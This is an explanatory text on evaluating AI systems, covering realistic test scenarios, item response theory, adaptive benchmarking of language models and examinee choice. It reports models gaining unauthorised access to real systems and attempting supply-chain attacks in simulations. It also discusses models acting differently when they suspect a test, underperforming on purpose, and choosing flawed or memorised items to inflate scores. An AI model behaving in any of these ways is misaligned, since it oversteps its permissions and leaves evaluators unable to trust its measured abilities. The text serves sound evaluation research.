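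Testers could make a scenario more convincing by using real computers and websites, but this can cause real harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A configuration error in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In a fourth incident, the AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access during its tests.

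The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In these follow-up tests, the institute used Petri to simulate everything outside the model, so the actions could not harm anyone. The institute had also turned off the filters that normally block such activity, so the results show what the model would attempt, not how often an attempt would succeed in normal use.

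A model that suspects it is in a simulation might behave better because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Testers can check for this by running matched scenarios that differ only in how artificial they look, and confirming that the model notices the opportunity to misbehave equally often in both. If it behaves the same way in both, simulated results are a better guide to real use. If not, the difference gives testers an idea of how far the more artificial version misleads them, and in which direction.

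## Adaptive tests and exams with a choice of questions

Red-teamers look for a system's worst failures, while an exam is meant to estimate general ability from a limited number of questions. An adaptive test usually gives a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. This resembles the halving search for a cut-off, but a single answer never rules anything out, because strong test-takers sometimes slip and weak ones sometimes guess correctly. A fixed formula picks the questions, so the test-taker can influence the selection only through its answers.

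### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Most adaptive tests rest on item response theory, a set of statistical models that educational testers developed for exams. An item is a single test question. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. Typically, the average test-taker has an ability of 0 and most people fall between −2 and 2. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50 percent. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply the probability changes around that point. A test-taker one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73 percent chance of answering correctly if *a* is 1 and an 88 percent chance if *a* is 2. With *a* at 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with an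 item in place of the second behaviour. Some versions add a third parameter for guessing, since even the weakest test-taker gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

The formula also shows how much an answer would reveal about ability. Statisticians call this quantity the item's information:

*I* = *a*² × P × (1 − P)

With a discrimination of 1, an item that matches the test-taker's ability provides 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of information. An item three units harder has a success probability of about 4.7 percent. Because a wrong answer is almost certain, it provides only about 0.045 units, so one matched item provides more information than five of the harder ones.

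Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of about 11, which takes 45 matched items or 246 items that are three units too hard. Doubling the discrimination of a matched item quadruples its information to 1. But the same item provides only 0.01 when its difficulty is three units from the test-taker's ability, so highly discriminating items are useful only near the right difficulty.

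### Estimate, select, update, stop

Before the test, its designers need answers from many earlier test-takers to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. The test itself then repeats a short loop:

1. Start with an estimate of the test-taker's ability, usually 0.
2. Select the unused item that carries the most information at that estimate.
3. Record the answer and update the estimate to fit all the answers so far.
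4. Stop when the standard error is small enough or the test reaches its maximum length. Otherwise, select another item.

Suppose the ability estimate is 0 and two items remain. One has a difficulty of 0.2 and a discrimination of 1, and provides 0.25 units of information. The other has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5, and provides 0.34 units, so the rule selects it even though its difficulty is further from the estimate. If the scoring starts from a bell curve of abilities around 0, a right answer raises the estimate to 0.84 and a wrong one lowers it to −0.21. The wrong answer changes the estimate less because it was more likely, with a probability of 82 percent under the formula.

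### Shorter tests for language models

Researchers now use this loop to shorten benchmarks, with language models as the test-takers. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated the items' parameters from the results of 102 models on six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at many points during training. To check the scores, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that measures the same skill.

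With 50 adaptively chosen items per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by an average of 8.8 places. Ranks predicted from ordinary accuracy were off by 15.2 places with 50 random items and by 9.1 with 500. On MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions, the adaptive test used one-fiftieth as many items as random selection, but it predicted ranks better and its results fluctuated less during training.

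Much of the improvement in prediction came from the scoring formula. Applying it to 500 random items reduced the error from 9.1 places to 8.4, and adaptive selection reduced it only slightly further, to 8.3. The main benefit of adaptive selection was steadier scores from one point in training to the next. It also picked fewer mislabelled questions, because a question with a wrong answer key tends to be poor at separating strong models from weak ones. A set of 100 random MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

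Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a similar system called ATLAS from the results of more than 3,000 models. It picks each item at random from the five most informative, to avoid relying too heavily on a few questions, and gives every model between 30 and 500 items. The table shows its results with the strictest stopping rule, a standard error of 0.1. The errors are average differences from the full benchmark.

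| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |

HellaSwag has about 5,600 items, so using 41 is a reduction of more than 99 percent. But 100 random items were about as accurate as ATLAS for estimating the percentage a model would get right on the whole benchmark. Compared with that random sample, ATLAS used 30 to 59 fewer items and gave a better estimate of ability.

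The stopping rule also underestimated the error in two of the three cases. A standard error of 0.1 should mean an average error of about 0.08, but the actual average was nearly twice that on HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,815 confidential medical multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national exam. The questions' parameters came from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. Each model answered every question and also took an adaptive test that stopped when the standard error of its ability estimate fell to 0.3. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full set.

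Most of this reduction came from accepting a less precise estimate. In simulations with a similar stopping rule, the adaptive test needed 58 of the 2,815 questions and random selection needed 89, so adaptive selection shortened the test by about a third. The short tests stopped at a typical error of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the full set in the simulations.

Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full test. This is surprising, because 14 pairs of models ranked next to each other on the full test differed by no more than 0.02, while the adaptive estimates were typically off by 0.15. The order within each of those pairs should have been close to random, so repeating the adaptive test would probably change some of the ranking.

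The strongest model, OpenAI's o1, had an estimated ability of 2.25, but the hardest question had a difficulty of only 1.44. The adaptive test took 73 items to measure o1, compared with 23 for some weaker models. The model answered about 90 percent of questions correctly on both the adaptive and the full test, but would have answered only about half correctly if their difficulty had matched its ability.

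### What the savings cost

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on more efficient evaluation and identifies several drawbacks of adaptive selection. One is delay, because the test needs each answer before it can choose the next item. If each answer takes ten seconds, 40 items in sequence take nearly seven minutes. A tester who can send 500 questions at once would finish all 5,600 HellaSwag items in about two minutes, but would use much more computation.

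Models also receive different sequences of items, which makes their results harder to compare directly or reproduce. Ling and colleagues recommend keeping a complete log of each model's test. The chosen items may also no longer represent the whole benchmark, so a plain average would mislead, as it would with red-teaming results. For example, if the mathematics items in a test of mathematics and history distinguish better between models, the test might consist almost entirely of mathematics.

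Collecting the earlier answers can take more work than the short tests save. ATLAS took them from a public leaderboard, but a team that had to run 3,000 models on all 5,600 HellaSwag items would need to collect nearly 17 million answers. Each adaptive test saves about 5,560 answers, so the team would have to test about 3,000 more models to save as many answers as it had collected.

The item estimates also become less reliable as new models are released. Li and colleagues estimated item parameters for a science benchmark from models released before May 2024, then tested later models. The average ability error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they divided the models at random. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no earlier model answered correctly all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot rank those items by difficulty when it is given to models stronger than any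 in the original data.

If there are few earlier test-takers, some items will look more discriminating than they are, and the selection rule will favour those items. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured this effect using 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. They repeatedly split the models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, these items were only 28 percent as discriminating in the other half. Statistical assumptions that penalise extreme estimates raised this to 68 percent, so the selected items still looked considerably more discriminating than they were.

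### How early answers steer the test

Suppose an adaptive test assumes beforehand that abilities follow a bell curve centred on 0, and each item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the current ability estimate. A strong test-taker with an ability of 2 gets the first three items wrong, which lowers the estimate from 0 to −0.40, then to −0.74 and then to −1.04. The test-taker answers the next seven items correctly, but their difficulty starts at −1.04 and rises only gradually. After ten items, the estimate is 0.33.

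The table compares this with a test-taker who gets seven right first and then misses three.

| Answers | Share correct | Difficulty of the last item | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong, then seven right | 7 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Seven right, then three wrong | 7 of 10 | 1.62 | 1.46 |

Both test-takers got 70 percent right, but their ability estimates differ by more than one unit. If both had answered the same ten items and got the same ones right, their estimates would be identical regardless of order. The early misses matter because they lead the test to give easier items, and seven right answers to easy items are weaker evidence of high ability than seven right answers to hard ones.

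Under the formula, a test-taker of ability 2 would miss all three opening items only about once in 1,700 tests. A fault that affects several answers in a row could make this much more common. For instance, a model might misunderstand the required answer format until it has seen a few questions, or a grading program might reject correct answers because of how the model wrote them.

The estimate partly recovers over a longer test, but in this example it would typically still be about half a unit too low after 40 items. The three misses still lower it because a wrong answer to an easy item counts in the formula as strong evidence against high ability. ATLAS's minimum of 30 items therefore protects against a bad start better than a ten-item limit would, but not completely.

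The example also shows why an adaptive test has to report ability instead of the percentage correct. When the items match each test-taker well, both strong and weak test-takers get about half of them right. If the test reported percentages, a test-taker could raise its score by missing the first few items and then receiving easier ones. Scoring by ability removes this advantage because easier items earn less credit.

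### Inconsistent answers and items for everyone

Testers can look for answer patterns that do not fit the estimated ability. Suppose two test-takers, each with an estimated ability of 0, answer one item with a difficulty of −2 and one with a difficulty of 2. The first gets the easy item right and the hard one wrong, which has a probability of about 78 percent. The second does the reverse, which has a probability of about 1.4 percent. Both have one right answer, but the second pattern is about 55 times less likely.

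A person-fit statistic extends this comparison to a whole test by measuring how improbable the answers are at the estimated ability. In exams for people, a poor fit can indicate cheating or carelessness, but it can also have an innocent cause, such as a gap in someone's education. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set their threshold to flag 10 percent of ordinary models, so a flag is a reason to look more closely, not proof of misconduct. Such checks can also help detect some cases in which a model deliberately underperforms.

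However, the check works poorly on a short adaptive test, because the test leaves out the items that would expose an inconsistency. In the run with three early misses, every item was near the current estimate, so neither a right nor a wrong answer was very surprising. At the final estimate of 0.33, the exact sequence of ten answers has a probability of about 0.0019, and a typical sequence on those items has a probability of about 0.0020, so the check would not flag the run.

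Giving everyone some fixed items covers this blind spot. Suppose the test adds ten items with a difficulty of 2. A test-taker whose ability really is 0.33 should get one or two of them right, while the strong test-taker should get about five. Five right answers would mean the low estimate is probably wrong. These items are inefficient for most test-takers, but they can show whether the adaptive part chose the right level.

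Fixed items also test basic knowledge that a strong test-taker might otherwise never have to show. Under the formula, a test-taker with an ability of 2 has a 95 percent chance of correctly answering an item with a difficulty of −1, so the selection rule is unlikely to choose it. Zheng and colleagues note that language models can answer complex medical questions but miss basic knowledge on which safety depends. They propose a compulsory set of such basic questions and would require a model to get some of them right to pass.

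A fixed test can also be short. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three aspects of behaviour explained 77 percent of the variation between models on eight benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context. Three fixed tests of 25 items measured these aspects with less than 2 percent of the original questions. Adaptive tests reproduced the scores on several benchmarks with about ten items each. The fixed tests use more items for a single benchmark, but every model answers the same ones and can answer them all at once.

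### People who choose their own questions

Some exams let test-takers directly choose which questions to answer, such as three essay questions out of five. Wainer, Wang and Thissen (1991) point out in *How Well Can We Equate Test Forms That Are Constructed by Examinees?* that this in effect gives people different tests. Choosing three questions out of five produces ten possible tests, which may not be equally hard.

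Testers normally correct for such differences by equating, which means adjusting scores so that the same score reflects the same ability on every version. Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, examine why this is so difficult when people choose their own questions. Suppose students who choose question A average 7 out of 10, and students who choose question B average 5. At least two explanations fit these results:

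- Question B is harder. The students who chose A would also have averaged 5 on B, and those who chose B would have averaged 7 on A. The two groups are equally able, so a fair exam would raise the scores on B by two points.
- The questions are equally hard. The students who chose A would have averaged 7 on B as well, and those who chose B would have averaged 5 on A. The scores need no adjustment.

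The exam's records are identical in both cases, because nobody knows how the students would have done on the question they skipped. Testing more students would not help, since each would still skip one question. Wainer and Thissen conclude that a fair exam with choice requires extra data from people who are assigned their questions and try their best. They also conclude that choice does not reliably bring out a person's best performance, so some students lose marks by choosing badly.

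*On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams* (Wang, Wainer and Thissen, 1995) describes an experiment designed to collect the answers that are missing when students choose their questions. Students chose which of several multiple-choice items they would prefer to answer, but then had to answer all of them, so the researchers could compare each student's performance on the chosen and rejected items. In an earlier report on the experiment, Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) conclude that an exam can offer choice and remain fair only when the choice is unnecessary.

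The paradox arises because the usual method of equating scores works if a student's choice is unrelated to how well they would have done on the other question, but students then have no particular reason to want a choice, and examiners could assign the questions at random. If students do know which question suits them, their choices depend on how well they would have done on the question they skipped. Examiners don't have those answers, so the adjustment can go wrong.

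Thissen and Wainer (1992), in *Choosing*, suggest that the questions people choose could alone measure their proficiency as reliably as grading their answers. A good chemist may recognise which problem is manageable, while a weaker one may pick a problem that only looks simple. But scoring people on their choices would be easy to exploit, because students who knew that strong candidates tended to choose question C could choose it too, even if they couldn't answer it.

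Choice may be appropriate when it is part of the skill being tested. Powers and Bennett (1998), in *Effects of Examinee Choice on a Test of Divergent Thinking*, start from the possibility that choice sometimes makes a test more valid, and study it with a test of how well people generate hypotheses about a situation. An exam for future researchers, for example, might reasonably include choosing a problem worth working on. But its score would mix choosing and solving, so a low score would not show which went wrong.

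### Choosing the difficulty

Self-adapted testing gives test-takers a narrower choice. They pick a difficulty level just before each item appears (Rocklin, 1994, *Self-Adapted Testing*). If the test already has reliable difficulty estimates, the scoring formula can account for the chosen level. Test-takers also cannot reject a question after seeing it. This avoids much of the problem with essay questions, where students choose based on what they know about each topic.

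In principle, picking easy items does not raise the expected estimate, but it makes the estimate less precise. A person who always picks items three units too easy, or three units too hard, needs more than five times as many items to reach the same precision as someone who picks items matched to their ability.

In Rocklin's review, some studies reported higher ability estimates when people chose the difficulty of their questions than when they took ordinary adaptive tests, while others found no overall difference. A higher estimate would also be hard to interpret, because control over the difficulty might help people show what they can really do, or the scoring might give slightly too much credit for the items they tend to pick.

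### What carries over to machines

The missing-answer problem applies to language models as much as to people. Suppose a company lets two models choose which programming tasks to attempt, and the first solves 80 percent of the tasks it attempts while the second solves 60 percent. The first model could be better at programming, better at judging which tasks to avoid, or attempting easier tasks. The company can't tell which explanation is right without results on the tasks each model skipped.

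Results on skipped tasks are much easier to get from a model than from students. Students who have answered one essay question may be too tired to do their best on the next, and they may have learned something from the first. Testers can start a fresh copy of a model for every task and have it attempt both the tasks it chose and the ones it rejected. This repeats the experiment by Wang and colleagues and requires some extra computing. If running every task would be too expensive, testers can use a random sample. The comparison would show how hard the skipped tasks are and how well the model chooses.

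Findings that depend on how people feel during a test are much less likely to carry over to models. Self-adapted testing may raise some people's scores because having control makes them more comfortable, but that is no reason to expect the same effect in a model. Item difficulties from human exams may not carry over either. A question that most medical students find easy can be hard for a model, and a wrong answer would then lower the model's estimated ability too much. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat their ability scores as an index of performance on one set of questions, not as a measure of a human-like trait.

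Letting a model choose its test questions is riskier than letting most people choose theirs, because the model may have memorised answers from a public benchmark during training. Suppose a model with an ability of 0 has memorised ten items with a difficulty of 2. Under the formula, it has a 12 percent chance of answering each one correctly, but it gets them all right. If it could choose those ten items as its test, its estimated ability would rise to about 2.9, under the same assumptions as in the earlier run. Scoring by difficulty cannot prevent this, because the listed difficulty applies only to test-takers who have not seen the answers.

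A model can benefit in this way without knowing that it has memorised anything. As with a proposer in self-set training, rewarding it for high scores would lead it to choose flawed items, including those whose listed difficulty is too high and those that the grader marks too generously. A student may discover a few such items over several exams, but a model in training can try thousands. Using confidential questions, as in the medical study, removes the advantage of memorised answers as long as the questions stay out of the training data. It does not correct wrong difficulty estimates or lenient grading, so testers would still need to assign some items themselves.
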